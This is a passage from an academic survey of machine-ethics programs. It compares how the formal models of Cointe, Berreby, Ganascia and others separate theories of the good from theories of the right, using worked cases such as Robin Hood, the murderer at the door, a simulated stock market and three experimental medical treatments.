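So under the model, B should die to protect A. This may be admirable, but the reason is odd. The rule is about endangering *others*, so B's own death counts against refusing only as a frustrated desire to avoid trouble. If the rule covered everyone, including B, this small change in the theory of the good would turn a clear verdict into a three-way dilemma. Refusing would then endanger B, and each of the three actions would satisfy one rule and break the other. Their rows in the table would be identical, so no tie-break that uses only the table could separate them.

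A more recent program, described in *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), gives the opposite answer in a similar case. It tests actions against a list of ethical properties, each with a priority, such as 100 for protection of life and 50 for truthfulness. It counts each action's violations at each priority, starting from the highest, and selects the action with fewer violations at the first priority where they differ. When an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates protection of life and lying violates only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie. Drechsler and Plump don't include refusing as an option. If refusing would get the speaker killed, as in the French example, it would presumably also violate protection of life, and the program would still select the lie.

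The designs give different results because Drechsler and Plump rank the rules, while Cointe and colleagues rank the principles and leave the rules unranked. P2 therefore counts a lie and a betrayal as one broken rule each. Most people think, as Ross did, that lying to the murderer is at least permissible. A designer could get that result from the 2016 model by writing an exception for murderers into the rule about lying. Drechsler and Plump deliberately avoid such exceptions. Their program still records the lie as a violation and chooses it only because the alternative ranks worse.

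They also treat ties differently. If two actions have the same violations at every level, their program reports that the ethical model is underdetermined, so that a person can decide or add another property. They warn that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". That criticism doesn't really apply to the lexicographic tie-break, which uses the agent's own less preferred principles and closely resembles their method of comparison. If the rows were identical, though, it would apply to whatever the agent did next.

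### Robin Hood's ranking

The Robin Hood program has six principles, which Cointe and colleagues call naive. Boissier and colleagues explain most of them:

- *perfAct*: the action is possible, moral and desired, and not immoral.
- *dutNR*: it is possible and moral but not desired, and not immoral.
- *desNR*: it is possible and desired, and not immoral.
- *dutFst*: it is possible and moral, and not immoral.
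- *nR*: it is possible, not undesirable and not immoral.
- *desFst*: it is possible and desired, whether or not it is immoral.

(For *desFst*, Boissier and colleagues in fact write "not undesirable" instead of "desired". Every action that satisfies *nR* would then satisfy *desFst* too, which contradicts their table. "Desired" fits it.)

With Paul as the only poor agent and Marian unmarried, the program evaluates eleven actions, which fall into three groups with identical rows:

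| Action | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | false | true | false | true | true | false |
| Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian | false | false | true | false | true | true |
| Give to any of four others, steal from Little John or Marian, wait | false | false | false | false | true | false |

None of the thefts is listed as immoral in the table. Robin wants to steal only from the rich, and his rule about generosity concerns only the poor.

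The published preference order is the order of the columns, with *perfAct* first. No action satisfies *perfAct*, because giving to Paul is the only moral action and Robin doesn't desire it. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, *dutNR*, so it is the rightful action, and the four remaining principles don't affect the result.

Now suppose that Robin prefers *desNR* to *dutNR* and that everything else, including the value supports, the moral rules and the table, stays the same. Giving to Paul is still moral, but it fails *desNR*, which is now the most preferred principle that any action satisfies. The rightful actions become stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian. Their rows are identical, so the tie-break can't reduce the three to one.

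This is good evidence that the division works in a program, since swapping two entries in a ranking changes what Robin should do without changing what he counts as moral. It is more doubtful that the swap gives him a different ethics. He has only put desires that are harmless, at least by his own rules, ahead of his duties. Many philosophers would say that he had become less conscientious, not that he had a new theory of right conduct.

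The three-way tie also shows how broad the model's definition of "dilemma" is. Before adopting that definition, Cointe and colleagues describe a narrower sense, in which a dilemma is a choice between options that are each supported by ethical reasons, and either choice brings some regret. B's choice at the door may be a dilemma in both senses, but Robin's choice between robbing Peter and courting Marian is one only in the broader sense, because only desire favours either option.

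### The judgment rules in the code

Both versions of the paper describe the lexicographic tie-break, but neither version's printed code implements it.

Under the 2016 rule, the program disregards a principle if any action satisfies a more preferred one. With a complete ranking, it in effect finds the most preferred principle that at least one action satisfies, and every action that satisfies that principle is rightful. Under the 2017 rule, which Cointe and colleagues print in the French version, the program disregards a principle only if some action satisfies a more preferred principle *and fails the less preferred one*.

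Write *S*(*p*) for the set of actions that satisfy principle *p*. An action *x* is rightful if it belongs to *S*(*p*) for some principle *p* that meets the following condition:

- **2016:** *S*(*q*) is empty for every *q* preferred to *p*.
- **2017:** *S*(*q*) is a subset of *S*(*p*) for every *q* preferred to *p*.

An empty set is a subset of everything, so whatever is rightful under the 2016 rule is also rightful under the 2017 rule. The converse fails when one action satisfies two principles. Suppose an agent prefers *p* to *q* and has two available actions, *x* and *y*, and that *x* satisfies both principles:

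| Case | 2016 rule | 2017 rule | Lexicographic tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* satisfies only *q* | *x* | *x* and *y* | *x* |
| *y* satisfies only *p* | *x* and *y* | *x* and *y* | *x* |

If *y* satisfies only *q*, it should lose, because it fails the preferred principle. The 2016 rule correctly eliminates *y*, since it disregards *q* when *x* satisfies *p*. Under the 2017 rule, *p* can override *q* only if some action satisfies *p* and fails *q*. Only *x* satisfies *p*, and it also satisfies *q*, so *q* still counts and *y* is rightful too. If *y* satisfies only *p*, it should lose on the tie-break, but neither rule eliminates it.

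The extra condition can only make more actions rightful, although it looks like an attempt to add the missing tie-break. In the 2016 version of the door case, the 2016 rule selects both telling the truth and refusing, which is the dilemma the tie-break was supposed to resolve. The 2017 rule selects all three actions, including the lie, because they all satisfy P1 and nothing can override a principle that every action satisfies. In Robin's table, every action satisfies *nR*, so the 2017 rule likewise makes all eleven rightful, including doing nothing and stealing from Marian.

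This flaw is in a few lines of code, and the lexicographic method described in the text is coherent. But the flaw matters for the claim that non-specialists could configure these agents. Someone who set Robin's values, rules, principles and preferences exactly as published could get one rightful action or eleven, depending on a part of the program outside those settings.

### Trading shares

Cointe and colleagues tested the model on a simulated stock market. Their earlier, smaller simulation had only two ethical agents, and *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier) describes it as limited by the performance of a laptop. The 2017 simulation in the French article had ten ethical agents, ten agents without ethics, and fifty random agents, which kept the market active by placing orders with random prices and volumes. The agents traded four stocks (AB Science,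 Accor, EDF and Legrand), and each started with a random portfolio worth about €500. Cointe and colleagues ran the simulation ten times, for 30 minutes each.

The agents without ethics compared a short-term average of a stock's price with a longer-term one, buying if the short-term average was higher and selling if it was lower. If the price moved too far from its average, they did the reverse. The ethical agents used the same strategy, but only to work out which trades were desirable. They then used their moral rules and ethical principles to determine which trades were rightful.

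The ethical agents' main value was "environment", which had three subvalues: promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting, and fighting climate change. The agents believed that EDF, the French energy company, produces nuclear power. One of their value supports treated trading a nuclear producer's shares as contrary to promoting renewable energy, and another treated it as favourable to fighting climate change. Any action in accordance with a subvalue of "environment" was moral. Cointe and colleagues don't print the matching rule for "immoral", but the agents evidently had one, because they judged trading EDF shares both moral and immoral under the same value. In the Robin Hood program, a conflict like this would leave the solver without an answer. The market program allows both verdicts because it stores "moral" and "immoral" as separate labels.

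The French article counts these transactions:

| Stock | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 |
| EDF | 0 | 0 |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 |

According to its caption, the figures are a total, but they must cover only the ethical agents, since some of the random agents had the job of trading EDF.

The ethical agents never traded EDF because of how their principles handled the conflict. In the earlier simulation, the agents had three principles, in this order of preference:

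1. It is right to do what is possible, moral, not immoral and desirable.
2. It is right to do what is possible, not immoral and desirable.
3. It is right to do what is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

All three principles contain "not immoral", so a single "immoral" label rules out an action, however many "moral" labels it also has. The 2017 agents also had a principle based on Aristotle's ethics, which evidently didn't permit the EDF trade either. The French article attributes the result to the agents' morals, but that is only half of the explanation, because their morals had labelled the trade both moral and immoral. The earlier paper more accurately states that none of the agent's principles counts an immoral action as rightful.

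A different theory of the right would give a different result with the same values and rules. One example principle in the 2017 slides is that an action is right if it is possible, desirable and moral according to at least one rule. Trading EDF would satisfy this principle, which Bonnet (2023) ranks first in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*. An agent with his ranking could rightfully trade EDF when the price was favourable, at least if no trade in Legrand was desirable at the same time.

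Selling is a kind of trading, so "never trading" also meant that an agent that received EDF shares at the start had to keep them, which a green investor might not expect. The value supports for nuclear power in the article mention only buying. If the agents had no others, selling EDF would have had no moral label, and they could have sold it whenever the price was falling. They made no sales, so the full program presumably covers selling as well.

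Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, accounts for just under half of the trades. The agents believed it had the FSC label for responsible forestry, which counted as good environmental reporting, so trading its shares was moral. According to Cointe and colleagues, the agents favoured Legrand for this reason and traded the other stocks for profit when nothing more ethical was possible. That may be right, but the counts don't establish it because they include no figures for the agents without ethics, which used the same price strategy. If Legrand's price crossed its averages more often, those agents would have favoured it too.

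The judgment rule raises a further doubt about this explanation. A desirable trade in Legrand satisfies all three principles listed above, while a desirable trade in Accor satisfies only the one that doesn't require the action to be moral. This is the case in which the 2016 and 2017 rules give different results. Under the 2016 rule, a trade in Accor would be rightful only when no desirable trade in Legrand was available, as the explanation requires. Under the 2017 rule, leaving the Aristotelian principle aside, both trades would be rightful at once. Which trade the agents made would then depend on how they chose between rightful actions, which the article doesn't specify.

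The simulation shows that the model can run as the decision procedure of a working agent, and that a few lines about values and principles can keep the agent out of a class of trades. Anyone could have deduced the zero for EDF from the rules, so it is more a check on the program than a discovery. Cointe and colleagues say that they weren't trying to demonstrate good investment performance. They also acknowledge, in the earlier paper, that they couldn't say what ethical behaviour costs an investor or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. The 2017 agents judged only their own actions, but *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* later used the same setting for agents that judge one another. No published run held the theory of the good fixed while varying the theory of the right, which would have been the natural way to test the division between them.

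### Does rightness depend on the other options?

Cointe and colleagues claim that rightness depends on the available options. Their example is a starving orphan who may steal an apple only if he can't get it honestly. They don't run this example through the model, but Robin Hood's principles are enough to do so.

Suppose that the orphan can steal the apple or go hungry. He desires to eat, going hungry is undesirable, stealing is immoral, and no rule counts any of his options as moral. All of them therefore fail *perfAct*, *dutNR* and *dutFst*, which leaves three principles. The last row is an honest way to get the apple, which may or may not be available:

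| Action | desNR | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the apple | false | false | true |
| Go hungry | false | false | false |
| Get the apple honestly | true | true | true |

Without the honest option, the only principle that any action satisfies is *desFst*, the least preferred of the six. Stealing satisfies it and is therefore rightful. When the honest option is available, it satisfies *desNR*, which the agent prefers to *desFst*, so stealing is no longer rightful under the lexicographic method or the 2016 rule. Cointe and colleagues intend this result.

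But the row for stealing is the same in both situations, because each principle gives the theft the same value whether or not there is an honest alternative. Only the judgment changes. In this example, then, the dependence on other options comes entirely from the ranking. None of Robin's six principles depends on the other options, and neither do P1 and P2 in the door case.

(The 2017 rule fails the test. The honest option satisfies *desFst* as well as *desNR*, so *desNR* can't override *desFst*, and stealing remains rightful. The French article therefore contains both the orphan example and a judgment rule that gets it wrong.)

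Even the final judgment doesn't always depend on the other options, since an action that satisfies every principle, like B's refusal, is always rightful under the lexicographic method. An agent with only one principle, such as *desNR*, wouldn't need to rank principles or compare actions, because any action that satisfied the principle would be rightful. By the criterion in the French article, such an agent would have no theory of the right, which can't be what Cointe and colleagues mean.

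However, some single principles do compare options. The version of the doctrine of double effect that Cointe and colleagues use requires that there is no way to get the good effect without the bad one, which depends on what else the agent could do. Bonnet's slides include Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's "Aristotelian" principle, which classifies an action as just or unjust by comparing its worst consequence with that of another action. The 2017 market agents used an adaptation of this principle. The model's definition allows for such principles because a principle receives the agent's set of actions as an input.

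A rule of this kind can even be called deontological. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a "deontic" agent that compares each step of its assigned task with the feasible alternatives, and takes an alternative if it would lead to a state that is preferable according to the agent's norms. In the test domain, the preferable states are those that avoid hazards. The agent has no ranking of principles, but whether it carries out a step still depends on what else it could do.

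Drechsler and Plump's program comes closest to the pattern Cointe and colleagues had in mind. A lie violates truthfulness whatever the alternatives are, and the program compares actions only when it has to choose between them. It treats even its strict rules this way, including non-discrimination, which no lower-priority benefit can outweigh. The program rejects a discriminatory action only if some alternative breaks no strict rule. If every option breaks one, the program reports that none is admissible, but its comparison function can still rank them by their other violations.

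## A second division, with a separate model of causes

In the case of the murderer at the door, Cointe and colleagues state the double-effect verdicts without deriving them. To derive them, a program would need a model of what each option leads to and whether the bad effect is the means of producing the good one. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) proposes a design with a separate part for working out causes. Like the 2016 process, the design came from the ETHICAA project and runs in Answer Set Programming. It also separates the good from the right, but it assigns several things to the opposite part from the 2016 process.

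Berreby and colleagues object to programs in which the programmer attaches the moral verdict directly to the action. One earlier program, for example, has a rule against intentional killing, but the programmer has to state whether each action is an intentional killing, so every new scenario needs a new program. Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to work out what each action amounts to from a description of the situation. They had already pursued this aim for the trolley problem and double effect in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015).

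### Four models

The 2017 design has four parts:

1. The *action model* takes in the actions under consideration. It contains the initial situation and a description of events, with their preconditions and effects. It simulates each action separately and puts out a record of which events occur and which facts hold at each moment.
2. The *causal model* takes in that record and the description of events. It puts out a list of which events are consequences of which.
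3. The *model of the Good* contains a list of values or rights, and a statement of how events bear on them. It puts out an assessment of events as good or bad.
4. The *model of the Right* contains the ethical principles. It takes in the list of consequences and, for principles that depend on how good the consequences are, the assessment from the model of the Good. It labels each action permissible or impermissible under each principle.

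The causal model follows chains of cause and effect. Turning on a tap starts the water running, and running water is a precondition of the bath overflowing, so the overflow is a consequence of turning on the tap. Berreby and colleagues call the overflow an automatic event because it happens as soon as its preconditions hold, without anyone having to choose it.

Unlike the 2016 process, this design has no desires and does not rank the principles. The absence of desires brings its theory of the right closer to the philosophers' version. Because the principles are unranked, the program stops at a list of verdicts, one for each principle. Berreby and colleagues say that they address how actions are assessed, not what the agent then does with the assessment, so an agent whose principles disagree would need some further way to decide.

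### Values, rights and weights

The model of the Good can define the good using values, rights, or both. With values, an event is good in relation to a value that it displays, bad in relation to a value whose opposite it displays, and neutral in relation to any other value. With rights, an event that involves people is bad in relation to any right that it negates and good in relation to every other right.

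In both cases the model evaluates events, including events that nobody chose. It can therefore represent that a rockfall that breaks a hiker's leg is bad, whereas the moral rules of Cointe and colleagues cannot do this. In this respect the model is much closer than those rules to what Hurka means by a theory of the good.

The program then gives each event a weight. For every value or right that the event bears on, it multiplies three numbers: the number of people affected (*n*), the weight of each of those people (*t*), and the weight of the value or right (*m*). The weight of an event *e* is

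*W*(*e*) = (sum of *n* × *t* × *m* where *e* is good) − (sum of *n* × *t* × *m* where *e* is bad)

If helpfulness has weight 3, politeness has weight 1, and each person has weight 1, an event that helps five people but is rude to them has weight 5 × 1 × 3 − 5 × 1 × 1 = 10. An action's weight is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

Setting the weights involves many ethical judgments. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might count for more than saving adults, and harming healthy people for more than harming declining patients. They acknowledge that assigning the weights is difficult and present their method as only an introduction to the problem.

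### The principles

The model of the Right contains five consequentialist principles and three deontological ones:

| Principle | Forbids an action if | Uses the model of the Good? | Compares options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely bad effects | it has a bad consequence and no good one | yes | no |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst consequence | yes | yes |
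| Benefits versus costs | its total weight is negative | yes | no |
| Act utilitarianism | another action has a greater total weight | yes | yes |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule whose instances have a negative total weight | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | no | no |
| Kant's formula | it causes an event that involves someone and is not its aim | no | no |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, or a bad effect leads to a good one, or its total weight is negative | yes | no |

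Some of these translations are rough, as Berreby and colleagues partly admit. They describe rule utilitarianism as adopting the moral rules that lead to the best overall consequences, but their program checks only that a rule does more good than harm. For double effect, they equate using a bad event as a means with intending it, which merges two of the doctrine's four conditions.

The program's version of Kant's formula is the least convincing. Kant prohibits treating people *merely as a means*, but the program forbids any action that affects someone in a way that is not the action's aim, which rules out even harmless side effects.

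### Three treatments

Berreby and colleagues test the design on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease that is "harrowing and difficult to live with". The doctor simulates giving each treatment to 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Only 20 of Gamma's 50 cures are direct. The other 30 patients would die without an organ transplant, and the organs come from the 30 patients whom the treatment kills. In the program, the deaths are a precondition of those 30 cures, so the causal model classifies Gamma as curing people by means of killing others.

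The doctor first takes the Good to be helpfulness. Curing is helpful, killing is the opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged is neither. In a second run, the Good is respect for the right to life. Only killing negates that right, so both curing patients and leaving them unchanged count as good. With all weights set to 1, the program's rules give these totals:

| Treatment | Helpfulness | Right to life |
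|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 20 + 30 − 30 = 20 | 20 + 30 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The published verdicts with helpfulness as the Good are:

| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely bad effects | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Least bad consequence | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
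| Benefits versus costs | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Code of conduct | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Kant's formula | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |

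With the right to life as the Good, they are:

| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely bad effects | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Least bad consequence | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Benefits versus costs | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | permissible |
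| Code of conduct | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Kant's formula | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

Three rows change. Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha. Alpha's total is no longer negative, so it now passes benefits versus costs, and it passes double effect for the same reason. Gamma fails double effect in both tables because its transplants depend on the deaths. (As printed, the double-effect rule would permit Alpha in both tables, because it looks up the benefits-versus-costs verdict under a name that the program doesn't use. The published table matches the rule with the name corrected.)

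The other five rows stay the same. Two of them, the code of conduct and Kant's formula, are what Berreby and colleagues call purely deontological. They use nothing from the model of the Good, so changing it cannot affect them. The code of conduct depends only on whether an action causes a killing, and all three treatments cause one. Kant's formula also depends on the doctor's aims, which the designer lists in the model of the Right.

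The three consequentialist rows could have changed but do not in this case. Each treatment cures somebody, so none has purely bad effects. The least bad consequence depends only on the worst event, and 20, 25 or 30 deaths weigh the same under both definitions of the Good. For rule utilitarianism, all three treatments fall under a single rule about giving "uncertain cures", whose total is positive in both runs (20 and 150). Alpha does more harm than good by the standard of helpfulness, but it is permissible because the good done by Beta and Gamma outweighs that harm.

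### How much of the change is due to rights?

The tables show that a designer can get different advice from the same principles by replacing only the theory of the good. They do not show that a doctor who cares about rights will choose differently from one who cares about helpfulness, because the difference comes entirely from the patients whom the treatment leaves unchanged.

In the right-to-life run, each patient the treatment doesn't kill counts as a good result. If *d* patients die, the total is (100 − *d*) − *d* = 100 − 2*d*, and the number of cures makes no difference. An inert pill would score 100, higher than all three treatments. This strange result for a theory of the good follows from the assumption that not violating a right is good in itself.

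Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia dropped that assumption in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version from 2018. An event is now good in relation to a right only if it restores the state that the right protects, as curing someone restores their health. The article doesn't apply this rule to the medical case, but the totals are easy to calculate. If the doctor recognises only the right to life, they are −20, −25 and −30, because the patients are already alive and curing them restores nothing that this right protects. Act utilitarianism still picks Alpha, but none of the treatments now satisfies the principle of benefits versus costs. If the doctor also recognises an equally weighty right to health, the totals are −5, 5 and 20, the same as with helpfulness.

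Adding up the numbers this way also assumes that one death cancels out one cure. Berreby and colleagues describe the helpfulness totals as the net gain in lives saved, but most of the cured patients were not dying, and the patients left unchanged survive with the disease. The French version lets a designer give good and bad effects different weights, on the grounds that people often consider doing harm worse than failing to do good. If a death counts *k* times as much as a cure, the totals become 15 − 20*k*, 30 − 25*k* and 50 − 30*k*. Under act utilitarianism, the right choice is Gamma when *k* is below 3.5 and Alpha when it is above, and never Beta. The choice between Alpha and Gamma therefore depends on a number the designer has to supply, even if everyone agrees that helpfulness is the only value.

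The way the action model describes events can also change a verdict, although Berreby and colleagues intend the model to be free of ethics. The 2017 program treats each treatment's deaths as a single event (20 for Alpha, 25 for Beta and 30 for Gamma), so only Alpha passes the test of the least bad consequence. The French version divides the patients into 20 groups of five and treats each group's death as a separate event. The worst single event is then the same for every treatment, so all three pass. Berreby and colleagues notice this and add a variant that totals the bad effects, under which only Alpha passes again.

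### Where the ban on killing goes

Cointe and colleagues store "killing a human is immoral" as a moral rule, so it belongs to their agent's theory of the good. Berreby and colleagues put the ban on killing in the model of the Right, as part of a code of conduct, and would put a ban on lying there too. They cite the Ten Commandments and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva as sources of such rules.

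This placement lets the program represent the disagreement about Thomson's transplant surgeon. Gamma, which kills some patients and uses their organs to save others, closely resembles that case. With helpfulness as the Good, act utilitarianism recommends Gamma and double effect forbids it. Two doctors who follow these principles agree about what is valuable and disagree only about what a doctor may do to bring it about. In the 2016 process, a designer would have to rewrite the moral rules as well as the principles to turn one doctor into the other.

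Killing still appears in the model of the Good, as an event that is the opposite of helpful or that violates a right. Enough cures can outweigh it there, but nothing can outweigh it in the code of conduct, which doesn't weigh killing against other events. Cointe and colleagues' label "immoral" differs from both and is closer to Ross's prima facie duties.

The 2017 design has no obvious place for the kind of duty Ross described. A designer who wanted the agent to keep its promises except in emergencies could make fidelity a weighted value, much as the ideal utilitarians did in reply to Ross. Alternatively, the designer could ban promise-breaking, either outright or with exceptions written in by hand.

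Rights also belong to both the good and the right. Berreby and colleagues count respect for rights as part of the Good, an idea they take from Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism of rights". Nozick used the phrase for a view he rejected. He regarded rights as agent-centred constraints, which one may not violate even to prevent more violations. A program that followed Nozick's own view would put rights in the model of the Right. Berreby and colleagues recognise that a right is both a state of affairs for the person who has it and a constraint on everyone else, but their model of the Good represents only the state of affairs.

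Prohibitions placed in the model of the Right can still depend on the Good. The French version changes Kant's formula so that an event "involves" someone only if it is bad for that person, according to the model of the Good. This fixes a problem with the 2017 rule, which would have prohibited a treatment merely because it left some patients unchanged. But Kant's formula now depends on the theory of the good, although the article still calls it purely deontological.

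Suppose the doctor's only value is respect for the dead. Then killing patients is not bad, so the formula permits Alpha and Beta. Taking organs from the dead is bad, but the article counts any event that cures someone, such as a transplant, as one of the doctor's aims. The formula therefore also permits Gamma, which Kant's formula seems meant to rule out.

### Comparing options or judging each act alone

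Berreby and colleagues distinguish *relative* principles, which compare an action with the alternatives, from *independent* principles, which judge each action by itself. The principle of the least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism are relative, and the other five are independent.

The difference appears if we add a fourth treatment that cures 30 patients and kills nobody. With helpfulness as the Good, this treatment scores 30, so act utilitarianism now forbids Gamma. Benefits versus costs still permits Gamma, whose total is still 20, and the code of conduct still forbids it.

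Double effect, as Berreby and colleagues state it, still permits Beta, although the new treatment cures just as many patients without killing 25 others. The version Cointe and colleagues use would forbid Beta here, because it requires that there be no way to get the good effect without the bad one. Berreby and colleagues leave that clause out, which makes their version independent. Whether the doctrine is relative or independent therefore depends on which version the programmer uses.

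The 2017 paper says that relative principles yield a single permissible action, but two actions can tie, and rule utilitarianism permits either all or none of the actions under a rule. The French version separates two questions: whether a principle compares an action with the other options, and whether it selects the best option or sets a threshold. A principle that selects the best option always permits something, but a threshold can rule out every option, as the code of conduct does for the doctor, who has no option of withholding treatment.

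Rule utilitarianism looks at other options but also sets a threshold, which has odd results. In the French version, Alpha falls under a rule against supporting animal experiments, while Beta and Gamma fall under a rule against using treatments that haven't had clinical trials. Beta scores 5 and Gamma scores 20, so the total for their rule is 25 and both are permissible. Berreby and colleagues then add respect for the dead as a value, with the same weight as helpfulness. Gamma's 30 organ donors reduce its score to −10, and the rule's total falls to −5. Beta becomes impermissible, although nothing about Beta has changed. Under act utilitarianism, the same addition makes Beta the only permissible treatment.

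Five of the eight principles are independent, which is further evidence against Cointe and colleagues' view that comparison with the alternatives distinguishes the theory of the right from the theory of the good.

Berreby and colleagues also define one principle as stricter than another if, in every situation and with every compatible theory of the good, the first permits only actions that the second permits. Double effect is stricter than benefits versus costs because it includes the same test along with others. Benefits versus costs is in turn stricter than the ban on purely bad effects. Neither act utilitarianism nor double effect is stricter than the other, as Beta and Gamma show.

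### Prevention, omission and the ACE framework

The 2017 causal model covers what an action brings about, but not what it prevents. This matters for the trolley problem, where the purpose of acting is to prevent five deaths. In the French version, an agent can push one person off a bridge to stop the train, or switch the train to a side track where two people are standing. Both actions save the five. If the program counts only the deaths that the actions cause, pushing scores −1 and switching −2, and the principle of benefits versus costs forbids both. If it also counts the deaths they prevent, the scores are 4 and 3, and both are permissible. The two calculations use the same theory of the good and the same principle, and differ only in their account of causation.

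The extended causal model also represents the different ways the five survive. Switching saves them by diverting the train, which would work even if the side track were empty, whereas pushing saves them only because the train hits the person from the bridge. Double effect therefore permits switching and forbids pushing. Under act utilitarianism, pushing is better because it kills one person and switching kills two.

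People can also be responsible for what they fail to do, such as not rescuing a drowning child. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia had the program check whether an outcome was avoidable and whether the agent had made it unavoidable. Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia rebuilt the design in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) to handle omissions, plans of several actions, and several agents acting at once. The framework, whose name is short for Action-Causality-Ethics, separates general rules from knowledge about a particular domain and specifies what extra information each ethical principle needs.

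ACE has three models instead of four. The theory of the good and the theory of the right are still distinct but are now two parts of a single ethical model. The main boundary separates how the world changes from how to judge those changes. This seems reasonable given the earlier results, since the two ethical parts share information (double effect, for example, needs both), while all the principles depend on the causal model.

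Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, concentrated on the causal part and argued that many programs in the field use shortcuts that distort the ethics. In the trolley problem, some programs treat death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it look like shooting someone. Others compare the situation before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone near the track before the train is diverted, such a program attributes that death to the person at the lever.

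Causes are harder to identify when more than one is sufficient. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, a village gets its water from a plant that can't treat water above a certain level of pollution. A factory that makes internet-connected speakers and a factory that makes life-saving medicines each discharge enough waste to reach that level. Asking whether the village would have kept its water if one factory had stayed shut doesn't identify the cause, because the other would have cut it off anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore formalise the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both factories are causes if they discharge at once, but if the speaker factory discharges first, it alone is the cause, because the damage is done before the medicine factory starts. Under a code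 that forbids cutting off people's water, the medicine factory would therefore have done wrong only if both discharged at once.

Their definition assumes a world that changes in discrete steps and without chance. It also does not resolve conflicts between principles. SCAI's *Merging action models to non-monotonic and deontic logics*, which describes Sarmiento's doctoral project under Ganascia, says that work with causal models had not really dealt with ethical conflicts. The project aims to combine consequences, obligations and conflicts between norms in one model.

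In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) return to the theory of the good and drop the numerical weights. They argue that weights can introduce arbitrary quantities that bias the decision. Their program ranks the options separately on each criterion and combines the rankings by a voting rule, such as counting how many other options each one beats in pairwise majority votes. A designer can give some criteria absolute priority over others. They use the program to rank three job-recommendation systems by privacy, fairness and performance. One system comes first, or joint first, under all four priority orders they try.

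The method ranks the options, with no separate principle that declares any of them permissible or forbidden. It avoids having to say how many cures are worth one death. For the doctor's treatments, though, it would produce the order Alpha, Beta, Gamma for fewest deaths and Gamma, Beta, Alpha for most cures. If the two criteria have equal priority, every pairwise vote is a tie and so is the final ranking. If deaths have priority, the program picks Alpha, and if cures have priority, it picks Gamma.

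## The division in agents that learn or plan

The agents described so far derive their verdicts from stored statements, usually judging one action at a time. Many other agents choose long sequences of actions with uncertain results, and do so by maximising a number called the *reward*. A researcher who wants such an agent to behave ethically has to decide what to put into the reward and what to keep outside it.

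### Reward and constraint

At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position on a map. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which can be negative. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and gradually finds the policy with the highest expected total reward. A planning agent already has a model of what each action leads to, so it can calculate this policy in advance. In both cases, later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones.

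A *constraint* is a condition that a policy must meet regardless of its reward. Suppose a hospital delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute it takes, and could save six minutes by driving through a room where a patient is asleep. If it also loses 5 points for entering the room, it takes the short cut. If it loses 7, it goes round, but it would still drive through such a room to save eight minutes. With a constraint against entering the room, the robot goes round however long that takes.

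An agent's reward can be read as its theory of the good, and its constraints as its theory of the right. Reward comes in degrees, as goodness does, and a policy either meets a constraint or doesn't, much as an act is either forbidden or not. On this reading, an agent with a reward and no constraints looks like a consequentialist.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, work out a similar comparison for agents that have only rewards. An action is good in a given state if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total. An action with a negative reward can therefore still be right, as a visit to the dentist can. (This fits badly with a list of differences that they take from the philosopher Selim Berker, on which good and bad depend on the alternatives and right and wrong don't. A reward of +1 stays the same whatever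 else the agent could do, but whether an action belongs to the best policy depends on all the other options.)

They also argue that "moral" has no clear meaning for such an agent unless it has a moral reward separate from its task reward. Even then, a single moral reward can represent only one way for an action to be good, whereas promises and harms are different kinds of consideration and may not add up like numbers.

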